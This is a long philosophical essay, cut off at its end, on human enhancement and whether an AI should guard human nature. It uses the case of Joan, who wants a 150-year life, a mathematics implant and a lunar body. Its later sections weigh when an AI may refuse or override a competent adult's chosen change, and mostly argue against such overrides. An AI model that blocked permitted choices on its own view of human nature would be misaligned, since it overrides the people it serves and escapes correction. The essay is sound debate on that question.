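Vukov's definition has a stranger consequence for Joan, because he holds that a member of a natural kind can't stop belonging to it and continue to exist. If people with lunar bodies formed a new natural kind, Joan would die on the operating table, even though someone with her memories and plans woke up afterwards. It is easier to believe that she would still be human, with an unusual body and the same moral status as before.

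### A life with one author

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries about freedom as well as equality. *The Future of Human Nature*, first published in German in 2001, concerns parents who choose their children's genes:

1. To live as a free and equal person, someone must be able to see herself as the sole author of her life.
2. Someone whose parents designed her to suit their plans has to see them as co-authors.
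3. She can criticise her upbringing and try to throw it off, but she can't do this with her genes.
4. Parents who design a child in this way therefore damage her freedom and her equality with them.

Habermas makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

The obvious reply is that nobody chooses her own genes. A girl who inherits a talent for music by chance can ignore it just as easily as a girl whose parents selected it. Habermas would answer that only the second girl's genes reflect someone else's plans for her. This difference is real, but it matters mainly through what parents go on to do. A father who makes his daughter practise the violin for four hours a day may leave her less freedom than parents who chose a gene for musical ability and then let their daughter take up football.

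Even if the argument works for children, it doesn't count against Joan, who is an adult choosing for herself. It may count against an AI that blocks her choice. At 90 she would have a failing body partly because programmers had decided what a human body should be like, and she couldn't argue with their decision, just as a designed child can't argue with her genes. Habermas might say that the AI had only left her as nature made her. But if a treatment existed and surgeons were willing to provide it, an AI that kept it from her would be carrying out someone else's plan for her life.

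### Talents as gifts

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel objects to the desire for control that he sees behind enhancement. He argues that talents are gifts, in the sense that people are not entirely responsible for them, and that recognising this makes successful people humbler and more willing to share with the unlucky. If people chose their talents, he argues, they would tend to see success as something they had earned and misfortune as someone's fault. He concludes that widespread enhancement would weaken humility and solidarity.

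Sandel illustrates the point with insurance, which pools the risks of people who don't know how healthy they will be. Suppose an illness costs $100,000 to treat. Each year it affects 1.8% of one half of the population and 0.2% of the other. As long as nobody knows who is in which half, everyone pays $1,000 a year. If a genetic test reveals this, the lucky half can leave for a scheme that costs $200, and everyone else pays $1,800.

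In this example, though, the harm comes from the test. Suppose instead that everyone starts with a risk of 1.8%, and half of them buy a gene therapy that cuts it to 0.2%. If the buyers leave the pool, the others still pay $1,800, so they miss out on a benefit but lose no money. They may lose sympathy, however, since other people could now tell them that they should have bought the therapy. This loss of sympathy is Sandel's deeper concern, which the figures don't measure.

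The philosopher Frances Kamm replies that someone can want control for good reasons and still appreciate what she didn't choose. An act may also be permissible even when its motive is bad. Joan can be grateful for her musical ear and still want to do mathematics. Luck would also remain in her life, because she did nothing to deserve being born after the implant was invented.

Sandel accepts medicine because healing allows natural abilities to flourish. His view therefore relies on the distinction between treatment and enhancement, which Joan's requests blur. The idea of a gift doesn't rule out every change, either. A theological document from the Vatican (2026) describes personal identity as both "a gift and a task", a task that begins with the body a person is given. This would allow Joan some changes, though probably none as large as replacing her skeleton.

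### Does a good life need to end?

Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics when it wrote *Beyond Therapy*, thinks that mortality makes life better. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), he argues that people commit themselves fully to what they do because their time is short. In his view, serious ambition, love and the courage to risk one's life all depend on knowing that life will end, so a person who expected to live forever would lose much of what makes living worthwhile. He is sceptical even about an extra twenty years, and asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games.

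Angelus News' *In Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas, humanity is valued by embracing death* makes a similar point with a Jason Isbell song whose narrator tells his lover that if they were vampires, he wouldn't feel the need to hold her hand.

Joan, however, would still expect to die at about 150, and she would face many other deadlines before then. If she had a daughter, for example, the girl would be five for only one year. Americans also showed no clear sign of taking love or work less seriously as their lives grew longer.

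Kass has a better argument about why people want longer lives. He suspects that no extension would satisfy them, because they really long for wisdom, wholeness or something eternal, so someone who reached 150 would then want 200. This may be true of some people, but a woman who hopes to meet her great-grandchildren could get what she wants by living longer.

The philosopher Bernard Williams considers endless life in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who takes an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become so bored and cold that she stops taking it. Williams thinks something like this would happen to anyone. He holds that people have reason to go on living because of what he calls categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or bring up a child. These differ from a desire for a warm bed, which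 matters only on the assumption that one will be alive to sleep in it. An immortal person would face a dilemma:

- If her character stayed the same, everything that could interest someone like her would eventually have happened, and her categorical desires would run out.
- If her character kept changing, the interests of the person she became might have so little to do with hers that she would have no reason to look forward to that person's life.

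John Martin Fischer's "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) challenges the first half of the dilemma by distinguishing self-exhausting pleasures, like climbing a mountain to prove that one can, from repeatable ones, like hearing music or eating a good meal. People don't tire of repeatable pleasures if they space them out, so an immortal person with a steady character could have plenty to enjoy. As for the second half, people already change a great deal between 20 and 70, usually for reasons they accept, and most 20-year-olds still care about what will happen to them later.

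Fischer shows that boredom isn't inevitable, though some people might still get bored. This dispute matters less for Joan than it seems to, because 150 years is less than half of Elina's age. Williams also thinks death is a misfortune for anyone who still has categorical desires, so his view supports the lifespan treatment for as long as Joan has things she wants to do. The implant would give her more of them, connected to an ambition she already has.

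### What Leo XIV's encyclical asks of people

Pope Leo XIV takes up several of these themes in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical, or formal letter of teaching, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. In the third chapter, he discusses transhumanism, which he associates with the enhanced human being, and posthumanism, which he associates with a hybrid of human and machine. He likens the two movements to an "archipelago of conceptual islands" because both come in many versions.

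One of Leo's two main objections is that they treat weakness as a defect. He says it is anti-human to think that a full life means having more, being less vulnerable and controlling everything. According to National Catholic Register's *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, he thinks that people come to recognise everyone's dignity through their own experience of suffering and failure. Rowlands (2026), speaking at the encyclical's launch, added that people learn compassion and generosity partly through their limits, but stressed that the Church also tells a positive story about technology.

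His other objection is that people who see the human condition as an obstacle may come to value some lives less than others. They could then demand "necessary sacrifices" from the most vulnerable for the sake of improving the species.

Leo writes that Christians have long held that human beings are not confined by the boundaries of their nature and are called to go beyond themselves. For him, the authentic way to become more than human is through fulfilment in love, not through contempt for one's limits. At the launch, Cardinal Fernandez (2026) emphasised the warning that humanity "must not be replaced or surpassed".

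This has a precedent in ancient philosophy. Susan Levin, whose work Porter summarises, argues that Plato and Aristotle treated ideals as guides that people could approach but never reach, though transhumanists often claim both as forerunners. Anyone who achieved the perfect contemplation of Aristotle's god would no longer be human. Levin makes the same point about Prometheus, another transhumanist favourite, who gave people fire to help them thrive as mortals. She may well be right about the Greeks, but her argument is about perfection, and Joan only wants to enjoy algebra.

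The claim that limits teach compassion is a weak objection to Joan's plans, because she would still face many limits. By 150 she would have buried friends, failed to prove theorems and needed other people's help. Surgeons also remove a limit when they restore someone's sight, and nobody expects the patient to become less kind. The warning about sacrifices is more serious. It applies to a government that redesigned its citizens, or to a company that tested implants on people too poor to refuse, but much less to a volunteer who bears the risks herself.

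The encyclical also gives conservatives a reason to distrust an AI that enforces their view. Leo asks people to examine "what vision of the human person and society is embedded in the data" behind an AI. Rewarding typicality reflects a very reductive vision, in which a person is a set of usual measurements. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* criticizes Leo for never discussing artificial general intelligence, so the encyclical does not directly address whether a very powerful AI should keep people within human limits.

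### Religious and secular responses

Some Catholic readers want to apply the encyclical more widely. Camosy (2026) applies it to companies that screen embryos for many genes at once, and to a future in which laboratories make eggs and sperm from ordinary cells, an AI ranks thousands of embryos, and most are discarded. He would also apply its teaching on the body to people who use technology to change their sex. Unlike an embryo, which does not consent, an adult who changes her body is exercising the freedom that Sandberg defends. An AI that enforced Camosy's reading would therefore override the choices of many adults besides Joan, including some whose treatments doctors already provide.

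The evangelical pastor Leonardo De Chirico thinks Leo misses the main problem. He argues in *Pope Leo XIV's "Magnifica Humanitas"* (Evangelical Focus, 2026) that sin, not limitation, is most central to the human condition. Leo speaks of a duty to remain profoundly human, and De Chirico answers that people need to become new creations in Christ. On this view, keeping humanity exactly as it is can't be the goal, because its present state is broken. De Chirico expects the repair to come from God rather than from surgery.

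The Christian transhumanist essay *On the Magnificence of Humanity* shares Leo's concern for vulnerable people but contends that his humanism, which dates from the Renaissance, may lack the tools for a digital age. It proposes that Christians use technology, with prayer and discernment, on the way to becoming more than human. One reader replied that "more fully human" would be better, since "more than human" suggests that God's creation of humans was not enough. The wording affects what an AI would measure, because "more fully human" assumes a standard of humanity that Joan could come closer to, while "more than human" leaves the new standard open.

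Orban (2026), in *Where the Pope is right about AI*, rejects Leo's boundary altogether. He calls human limits "contingent rather than sacred" and compares the Church's condemnation of transhumanism to its condemnation of Galileo. The comparison is weak because observation could help settle Galileo's dispute about the movement of the Earth, but it can't show whether an 80-year lifespan is worth keeping. Orban is right that a limit isn't sacred just because people have always had it, but a contingent limit may still be good.

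The philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, agrees with Leo that human beings have a special dignity and argues that this view needs no theology. Leo himself says, in a passage highlighted by The Libertarian Catholic, that reason can find values in human nature that apply to everyone. Harcourt relies on Cora Diamond's observation that people object to eating one another even when no killing is involved, because they don't regard one another as food. They also give one another names instead of numbers and treat dead bodies with solemnity. Harcourt thinks these responses are part of human biology and come before any theory about them.

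His account distinguishes Joan from the contented robots better than a measure of typicality does. She would still have a name, a family and a face that others could read, and she would still die, whereas he calls a robot that stops working "a piece of rubbish". But people have often recoiled from those with unfamiliar faces or bodies, and an AI that learned what matters from human responses could learn that aversion too.

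### Is there a human nature to preserve?

All these critics assume that there is something definite to protect. The philosopher of biology David Hull disputed this in "On Human Nature" (1986):

1. An essential human nature would be a set of traits that every human being must have and no other creature has.
2. Species evolve because their members vary, and the traits typical of a species change over time.
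3. Organisms belong to a species because of their ancestry, and not because they match a list of traits.
4. There is therefore no essential human nature, and any trait that all humans happen to share may be temporary.

Hull also asked why people should have to be alike in order to have rights.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI protects 100 human traits, each found in 95% of people, and that the traits occur independently. Only about 0.6% of people would have all 100. If the AI treated any missing trait as damage, it would count more than 99% of people as damaged, even before anyone had an implant.

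In "A Plea for Human Nature" (2008), Edouard Machery replies that human nature can be the set of traits that humans tend to have because of their evolution, rather than an essence. Walking on two legs belongs to human nature in this sense even though some people can't do it. Fukuyama also defines human nature by what is typical, so Hull's argument doesn't refute his definition, but the fact that a trait is typical isn't a reason to preserve it.

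Buchanan takes this further in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). Human nature includes sympathy and a sense of fairness, but also hostility to outsiders and a tendency toward self-deception, so belonging to human nature doesn't show that a trait is good. People need some other standard to tell the good traits from the bad, and they can judge a proposed change directly by that standard. A follower of the philosopher G. A. Cohen might say that valuable things deserve protection even when better replacements exist, but this is also a claim about value.

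Fukuyama's best answer is that good and bad traits may be connected. If aggression also helps people defend themselves, a treatment that removed it might weaken that ability too. Buchanan doubts that human traits are so closely connected, since one part of an organism can often change without damaging others. Both could be right about different traits. The possibility of hidden connections is a reason to test Joan's implant carefully, make it removable, and find out, for instance, whether other patients who lost interest in music also lost interest in their friends.

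Buchanan allows that human nature may limit which kinds of life are good for human beings. A life without company is bad for nearly everyone, but it might not be bad for a creature with a different nature. If Joan changed enough, some things that had been good for her might no longer be. An AI that judged her new life by the needs of her old body could be mistaken even if it understood those needs perfectly.

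### What would go on the list?

Designers who wanted an AI to protect human nature would have to turn one of these accounts into features that it could recognise.

| Account | What the AI would protect | Where the list runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Fukuyama | The typical combination of reason, moral choice and emotion | No measure of how much change would break it |
| Buchanan on moral status | The capacity to understand and act on reasons | Nothing about changes above the minimum |
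| Habermas | Genes that no other person designed | Nothing about adults who change themselves |
| Sandel | Talents that nobody chose | Humility is an attitude, and unchosen talents don't guarantee it |
| Kass | A life with a definite end | No age at which it should come |
| Williams | A character and the projects that sustain it | No objection to a long life while the projects last |
| Leo XIV | Embodiment, dependence on others and love | No exact line between removing a weakness and despising it |
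| Harcourt | The ways people respond to one another | Little guidance when people respond with disgust |
| Hull | Human ancestry, if anything | No limit on how far descendants may change |

Several entries are attitudes rather than features of the body. An AI could hold everyone's lifespan at 80 years without making anyone more serious, and forbid every implant without making anyone humble. Joan might resent the machine that had refused her and feel little gratitude for the talents it had left her with. A conservative who cares about these attitudes has to persuade people to adopt them.

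Ancestry is the easiest entry to define. Unlike the typicality reward, it would let an AI reject the contented robots without rejecting Joan's long life, because Joan has human parents and the robots don't. But ancestry alone would also permit the AI to turn people into cheerful creatures that could no longer think, as long as they had human ancestors.

Adding Buchanan's capacity to act on reasons would rule that out and still allow all three of Joan's requests. The shorter list would not protect affection or compassion, since a cold and calculating person can also act on reasons. If designers added the emotions, they would nearly restore Fukuyama's combination and would have to decide how much of each emotion a person could lose. They would also have to decide whether Joan's love of music was on the list or was only something she happened to enjoy.

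## Is present humanity worth keeping even if something better could replace it?

Someone who can't say which human traits are good may still feel that humanity deserves protection because it exists and people care about it. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a general version of this thought in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), arguing for a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. This view is called conservatism about value, and it has little to do with conservative politics.

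### A thing and the value it carries

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain Cohen's view with a case in which Michelangelo could carve an even better statue, of Eve, but only by destroying his David and reusing its rare material. He is certain to succeed, and everyone agrees that Eve would be more beautiful. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would destroy David. Cohen thinks that such a person values the statue's beauty but not the statue itself. Valuing David means caring about that particular statue, and Eve can't satisfy that concern however beautiful she is.

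Cohen calls this particular valuing, and it applies to things that are good in themselves. Personal valuing depends on a person's relationship to the thing, as when a bride keeps her wedding dress or a musician keeps the battered instrument she learned to play on, though neither may be worth much to anyone else. Cohen also thinks people should accept some things as given, an idea close to Sandel's view of talents as gifts.

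On this view, a better replacement doesn't cancel the loss. If David, with 10 points of beauty, were replaced by Eve, with 12, the world would gain 2 points but still have lost David. Cohen allows that a large enough gain can justify the exchange, but says people should then regret what they gave up. Pugh and colleagues give the example of Jessie, a family's old and arthritic dog. If the family put her down to make room for a livelier puppy, they would fail to value her. If she were blind, deaf and in pain, they might be right to put her down, and they would be right to grieve.

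In the draft that Harry quotes, Cohen declines to say how much this truth should count against others. A philosopher can leave that open, but a designer who wanted an AI to share Cohen's bias would have to choose a weight, and so decide how large a gain would justify replacing what exists.

### From statues to people

Cohen himself applies the idea to enhancement. He imagines a man who inspects his own body and replaces the defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, until a lot of him is artificial. Cohen finds the scene "ghastly". He also considers a genetic change that would eliminate envy, and says he wouldn't want to remove all of humanity's bad features, because they are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures people cherish. He adds a personal reason for preserving human beings, which is that "they are us".

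Fukuyama worried that love might disappear along with jealousy, but Cohen could regret the loss of envy even if nothing else went with it. He does not have to claim that human nature is sacred or the best possible. Critics often ask why the accidental results of evolution should have any special worth. Pugh and colleagues point out that the accident is no problem for Cohen, because if people had evolved without envy, that would have been the nature worth keeping. A conservative who follows Cohen can admit that Joan's new life would be better than her old one and still have a reason against the change.

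But the bias favours whatever valuable things exist now, so it can't be tied to the date when an AI's training ended. Once Joan has her lunar body, she is an existing valuable creature with that body, and the bias counts against changing her back. An AI that measured every change from its starting state would instead favour changing her back. Cohen's view also explains what is wrong with the contented robots. Replacing people with them to get more happiness would treat people as containers for happiness.

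### What survives an enhancement

Pugh and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that Cohen's view supports a general case against enhancement. One is that improving something is different from replacing it. Carving Eve out of David destroys David, whereas Joan still exists after her operation. Another is that only particular people exist, and an abstract type called humanity may not be something anyone can conserve. Children who don't exist yet also have no features to keep, so Cohen's argument may not even apply to genetic changes made before birth, which he seems to have had in mind.

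Personal valuing also protects individuals. If Joan's neighbour is fond of her own unmathematical mind, governments and AIs have a reason to leave it alone. Joan has no such fondness for her boredom with mathematics. Cohen's followers could reply that all humans share a long biological history and may cherish the result together, so Joan would be altering something that belongs partly to everyone. Many people's love of Michelangelo's David is a good reason to stop its owner from smashing it, but it is much harder to see how other people's affection for ordinary brains could give them a similar say over Joan's.

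Some enhancements also conserve what people already have. Pugh and colleagues imagine Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting many things he hadn't done. Edward takes drugs that give him 30 more years and stop him from ageing, so he keeps the memory, hearing and strength he would otherwise have lost. Anyone who values existing people should be pleased. A critic could say that the present lifespan should itself be conserved, but lives of this length are recent, and through most of history most people died well before 40. So there is a conservative argument for Joan's lifespan treatment. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher goes further and argues that people may need biomedical enhancement to maintain their current values.

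Even reducing envy can conserve something a person values. In another of Pugh and colleagues' cases, Charles's pathological envy is ruining his marriage to Charlotte, and neither psychotherapy nor anger management has helped. He takes a drug that reduces a trait Cohen might want humanity to keep, but he takes it to save a marriage that matters more to him.

Other values can outweigh the bias as well. Cohen thought justice always does. He also wanted to stop brute luck from deciding how well off people are, and genes are a matter of luck, so his politics might require enhancing people born with fewer talents. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argue that people may need moral enhancement to prevent a small group from destroying the human race. If they are right, someone who wants humanity to survive may have to accept a change in its nature.

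The implant and the lunar body are harder to defend on conservative grounds, since both replace something. Cohen discusses a similar problem at All Souls, his Oxford college, which he wanted to keep its identity but not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues observe that the college could install electricity without losing its identity, but that a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would be an intrusion, however beautiful. They call a change "organic" if it keeps enough continuity with a thing's history, form and function. Speed doesn't determine whether a change is organic, since builders can wire a college in a week, and a tower built over decades would still spoil the quad.

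They suggest that this may be a reason to prefer pills, which adjust chemicals already in the brain, to synthetic parts, even if the parts would do more good. Learning mathematics by study would then be better than learning it from an implant. They admit the idea of organic change needs more work. Its application to materials isn't convincing, because an artificial hip is entirely synthetic yet lets a man go on walking to the same shops with the same friends. Continuity in what Joan does and whom she cares about seems more important than what her parts are made of. By that standard, the lunar body is the closest of her requests to the glass tower, mostly because it would take her to the Moon.

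### Is this just status quo bias?

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers were angry, mainly because they didn't want to lose the original. Economists tend to regard such preferences as irrational, but Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational. If Cohen is right, people have a reason to preserve valuable things that exist, and they would not have that reason if the things didn't exist.

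This partly answers the reversal test, in which Bostrom and Ord ask people who oppose an increase in something to consider a decrease. Nebel's answer is that a change in either direction may damage something valuable, such as an existing way of life. Suppose each extra year of healthy life is worth 1 point, and any general change in lifespan would destroy a way of life worth 8. The net value of a typical lifespan $L$, compared with the present 80 years, is then

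$$W(L) = (L - 80) - 8 \quad \text{for } L \neq 80$$

If each extra year of life is worth one point and any change from a lifespan of 80 loses eight points, a lifespan of 75 scores −13 and one of 85 scores −3, so both are worse than staying at 80. Someone can therefore reject both changes without believing that 80 happens to be the ideal lifespan. But a lifespan of 90 scores +2 and one of 150 scores +62. With a fixed loss, conservatism works best against small changes, and transhumanists usually want large ones. To reject a lifespan of 150, a conservative would have to show that the loss grows with the size of the change, at least as fast as the benefit. Nebel calls this defense of conservatism partial, because the reasons for a change may outweigh the reason to preserve what exists.

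He also denies that existence alone is a reason to keep something. In one of his examples, a genie offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side at no cost and with no accidents. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because the British already drive there. An 80-year lifespan in itself seems more like the traffic rule than like David. But what people have built around that lifespan, such as the custom of stopping work while one still has grandchildren to spoil, may be more like David. If Joan were the only person to live to 150, that custom would continue without her.

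Nebel says he offers no new argument for conservatism about value, and he shows only what follows if it is true. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that the principle is status quo bias turned into a theory. The objection has some merit. Nebel cites research in which people tended to prefer whichever car colour the researchers had arbitrarily made the status quo, so people are clearly drawn strongly to existing things even when nothing of value is at stake. But he also cites the Book of Job, in which Job loses his children and God later gives him ten more. Nobody would call Job biased for wishing he still had the first ones. We can therefore trust the preference for existing things when it concerns children, but not when it concerns car colours. Joan's operation differs from Job's case in that nobody dies.

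### What Joan might stop caring about

Nicholas Agar offers a different reason to keep human beings as they are, based on what a changed person would lose. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but may not be for members of another. Posthuman lives might be excellent for posthumans, but people who became posthuman would lose touch with the experiences and attachments that now give their lives meaning. Agar thinks this is a good reason for human beings to refuse radical enhancement, which takes abilities far beyond what is now possible for people. He is much more favourable to moderate improvements.

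For example, someone who thought a thousand times faster than other people would experience a friend's five-second sentence as lasting more than 80 minutes. She might still love her friend, but they could hardly have a conversation, and she would probably start to prefer the company of people who thought as fast as she did.

Other philosophers have defended the preference behind Agar's argument. Robert Adams holds that people can reasonably prefer their own good lives to better ones that would be "too thoroughly different" in their projects and friendships. Nebel asks whether he would be better off as a great basketball player than as a decent philosopher. He would need much more athletic ambition and much less love of philosophy to live the basketball player's life, and he is inclined to think his actual attitudes can properly affect which life is better for him.

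This doesn't obviously count against Joan's implant, since her actual attitudes include an ambition to do mathematics. The implant replaces one of her interests with a new one and leaves her able to talk to everyone she knows. She should still take the loss of the old interest seriously. If most of her friendships began in orchestras, the loss may affect them too.

Agar also worries that people who expected to live extremely long lives would become too frightened of accidents to do much with them. If Joan is 40 and has 40 years left, a one-in-a-million risk of death reduces her expected life by about 21 minutes. With 110 years left, the same risk reduces it by about 58 minutes, so she has more reason to avoid motorbikes and mountain climbing. However, people with more years to lose don't seem to be more cautious at present. A 20-year-old has about three times as many years left as a 60-year-old,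 but young adults don't have a reputation for driving carefully. The worry is more plausible for someone who expects to live for a thousand years than for Joan.

### Loyalty to humanity

Bernard Williams thought that people could justifiably take humanity's side. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) sets out the argument of his essay "The Human Prejudice". Williams denies that the universe has a point of view from which anything is important. But human beings are important from a human point of view, which is the only one available to people deciding how to live. According to Williams, if human beings are trapped in a burning building, that is reason enough to rescue them, and rescuers don't need a further reason, such as the victims' intelligence.

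Williams then imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. According to Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), he thought only one question would be left: "Which side are you on?" He believed that anyone who sided with the aliens because their reasoning was sound would have misunderstood what ethics is for. He was suspicious of plans to perfect humanity for a similar reason, and warned that hopes for self-improvement "can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred".

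Julian Savulescu replies that a racist could equally claim that race is a basic reason needing no support. Williams thought racism was different because racists do try to justify themselves with further claims. Savulescu answers that this is an accident of history. Racists had to give reasons because the people they mistreated could understand them and object. No other species can do that, so nobody has yet made human beings defend their preference for one another.

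Savulescu also says that if the people in the burning building were permanently unconscious, far fewer rescuers would feel they had to do everything possible to save them. He concludes that rescuers are responding to personhood, meaning capacities such as self-awareness and autonomy, rather than to species. He, Pugh and Kahane think a rescuer should save an extraterrestrial with all those capacities before a permanently unconscious human. But they accept that the rescuer may save a conscious human before the extraterrestrial.

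Williams still has defenders. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) answers Savulescu's criticisms, and *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) tries to explain why transhumanists find views like Williams's so misguided. Savulescu seems right that the burning building case doesn't separate humanity from personhood. But his own alien case leaves some room for loyalty to humanity, as long as the respect owed to every person comes first.

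Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu try to give that loyalty a stronger justification in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016). They draw on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's view that partiality to a group needs both a shared history and something good that came of it. A former SS soldier shares a history with his comrades, but no good came of it, so it gives him no reason to favour them. Human beings have together produced science and art and developed the capacities that make them persons. This gives them a modest reason to favour one another, which can break a tie when choosing which of two people in danger to save. On a larger scale, it might permit people to save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation. It could also justify creating more human beings instead of superior posthumans, since nobody is harmed by not being created.

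None of this puts Joan on the other side. If she were trapped in a burning building with her lunar body, her neighbours would try to rescue her regardless of how her bones differed from theirs. She has a human family and a human past. Wanting to improve something is different from wanting to be rid of it. Parents who teach a rude child manners don't hate the child, and Charlotte would be more disloyal if she left Charles for a less envious man than if she encouraged him to take the drug. Williams's warning applies better to someone who wants a new body because she despises everyone who has the old kind.

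### When some people change and others do not

Suppose most people eventually make changes like Joan's, while her neighbour and a few million others don't. Humans of the present kind would still exist, and on a narrow reading of Cohen nobody would have destroyed anything, but the neighbour might still feel that something had been lost.

*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* suggests that present humanity may be worth keeping because a person's life has more meaning when she takes part in a "joint cultural enterprise" with people she will never meet. Much of this enterprise depends on natural features they share. Songs about growing old, for example, are moving partly because singer and audience are both aging. If most people stopped aging, an unmodified minority could keep singing these songs, but fewer and fewer listeners would know from experience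 what they were about.

The loss depends on how many people change. If 1% do, about 2% of randomly chosen pairs will have one changed and one unchanged person, and if half do, half of all pairs will. If 99% do, only one in a hundred people Joan's neighbour meets will be unchanged, like her. The loss also depends on what kind of change it is. Mathematicians and musicians already live on the same streets without difficulty, so a city where many people have Joan's implants might feel ordinary. A city where some people die at 80 and others at 150 would be stranger, because friends of the same age would be planning for very different futures.

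The three philosophers think even a complete change in human nature could preserve a shared history if it happened gradually enough, with each stage closely connected to the one before. They compare this to personal identity. A woman of 80 may have forgotten being five but remember being 40, when she still remembered being five. But connecting each generation to the last doesn't guarantee that different families stay connected to each other. If Joan's descendants and her neighbour's change slowly in different directions for 500 years, the two families may end up with little to say to each other, even though every generation understood its parents.

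Some Deaf people already fear a loss of this kind. Cochlear implants take nothing from a deaf adult who doesn't want one, and parents who choose them for a child usually have good reasons. But as more children grow up with implants and without sign language, a signing community may have fewer people to talk to, fewer jokes and fewer plays, which would be sad for those who remain.

Joan's implant could have a small effect like this immediately. Suppose she plays the viola in a quartet. The others can find another violist if only she leaves, but not if most of the town's musicians have come to prefer algebra. Joan could keep going to rehearsals after her operation, but she would be playing for her friends' sake, and they would probably notice.

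## When may an AI override a chosen enhancement, and what designs would serve both sides?

Someone can agree with Cohen that present humanity is worth keeping and still deny that an AI should stop Joan from changing, because it takes further premises to show that an AI should enforce the preservation of something valuable. Many people find it sad when a language loses its last fluent speaker, and think governments should pay for lessons and dictionaries to prevent this, but hardly anyone thinks the police should stop parents from raising their children in another language.

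### From value to enforcement

An AI could justifiably override Joan's choice only if the loss to humanity outweighed her claim to run her own life. If she alone changes, about eight billion unchanged people remain, so the loss is small. Her claim is strong because the body and brain are hers. If most people want to change, humanity stands to lose more, but an AI would also have to override more people to prevent it. The chance that a way of life may not survive once most people leave it is little reason to stop the first person who asks.

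Enforcement would also have to be accurate, and an AI will sometimes refuse the wrong people. Suppose 10,000 people ask for an implant that would seriously harm 100 of them. An AI that correctly identified 90% of those 100, but wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else, would block 90 people who would have been seriously harmed and 990 who would not. That might be acceptable if a mistaken refusal only meant spending an afternoon with a second doctor, but it would be very hard to defend if every refusal were final.

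The last premise is about who enforces the rule. The United States banned the sale of alcohol by constitutional amendment in January 1920 and repealed the ban by another amendment in December 1933, after many supporters had seen its effects and changed their minds. An AI that guarded the goal of keeping Americans sober would still be enforcing the ban. So someone who would accept a law against lunar bodies as an experiment can reasonably reject an AI that enforces the same rule and that nobody can overrule.

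### Grounds for stopping a competent adult

A competent adult is someone who can understand and weigh a decision. Even people who think such adults should normally decide for themselves usually allow exceptions. Four possible grounds for an exception apply to Joan's requests to different degrees.

| Ground | Life to 150 | Mathematical implant | Lunar body | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
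| Defective consent | If someone misled or pressured her | The same, and she can't sample the new taste beforehand | If someone misled or pressured her | A pause to put the defect right |
| Irreversibility | Hardly, if she can stop the treatment | Only if surgeons can't remove it | Strongly | A delay while she can still learn something |
| Harm to others | Fewer openings for younger people | Pressure on rival mathematicians | Little, for one volunteer | Limits on the harm itself |
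| Effects on children | Only if she passes the change on | Only if she wants one for a child | Only if she passes the change on | Limits on what she chooses for a child |

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discusses a man about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill thinks the man should normally be free to take the risk once he knows about it. An AI could treat Joan the same way. If the manufacturer had hidden that one implant in fifty causes seizures, the AI could halt the operation until she knew. Her ignorance of the risk can justify a pause but not a permanent ban, because it ends once she is told.

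An AI might misuse this ground by treating the request itself as evidence of poor judgement. To prevent that, designers could hold people who ask for a change to the same standard as people who refuse one. A doctor may ask a patient who refuses chemotherapy to explain the risks in her own words, and an AI could ask Joan to do the same for the implant. Requiring her to know what loving mathematics feels like would be too strict, since people decide to have a first child without knowing what being a parent feels like.

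Irreversibility matters most for the lunar body. Suppose Joan has an 80% chance of thriving in it, which she values at 10 points, and a 20% chance of regretting it, which she values at −30. Going ahead immediately is worth 2 points on average. If spending six months in a lunar settlement first lowered her total by 1 point but showed her which outcome to expect, the average would rise to 7, because she could decline the body if she learned she would regret it. If the six months taught her nothing, the average would fall to 1. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait only while there is something to learn, and people already make irreversible choices such as donating a kidney.

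The lifespan treatment is nearly the opposite case, because Joan could presumably stop taking it, but the ageing it prevents might be impossible to undo. An AI that is cautious about irreversible change should also be cautious about withholding the treatment.

The most familiar reason to override a chosen enhancement is harm to others. If an implant made people violent, few transhumanists would defend a right to it. A less direct danger is that enhanced and unenhanced people might stop feeling spontaneous empathy for one another. Blackford thinks this could undermine cooperation and even cause civil strife, so he urges caution about which radical enhancements societies introduce and how suddenly. His concern is about whole populations, and a single person's enhancement, like that of the mathematician who used to play the viola, is unlikely to have these effects.

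Joan has asked for these changes only for herself, but she might later want them for a daughter. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so parents should not close off choices the child could make as an adult. A long, healthy life would close off very few choices. A body adapted to the Moon might keep the girl from ever living comfortably on Earth, though an ordinary body might suit her just as badly for life on the Moon. The implant could usually wait until she was old enough to decide, unless it worked only in a developing brain. Waiting can also close off a choice, as it can for children born deaf, because cochlear implants work best when given early. An AI could have grounds to block some of these changes for a child but not for Joan.

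### When rivals feel they must keep up

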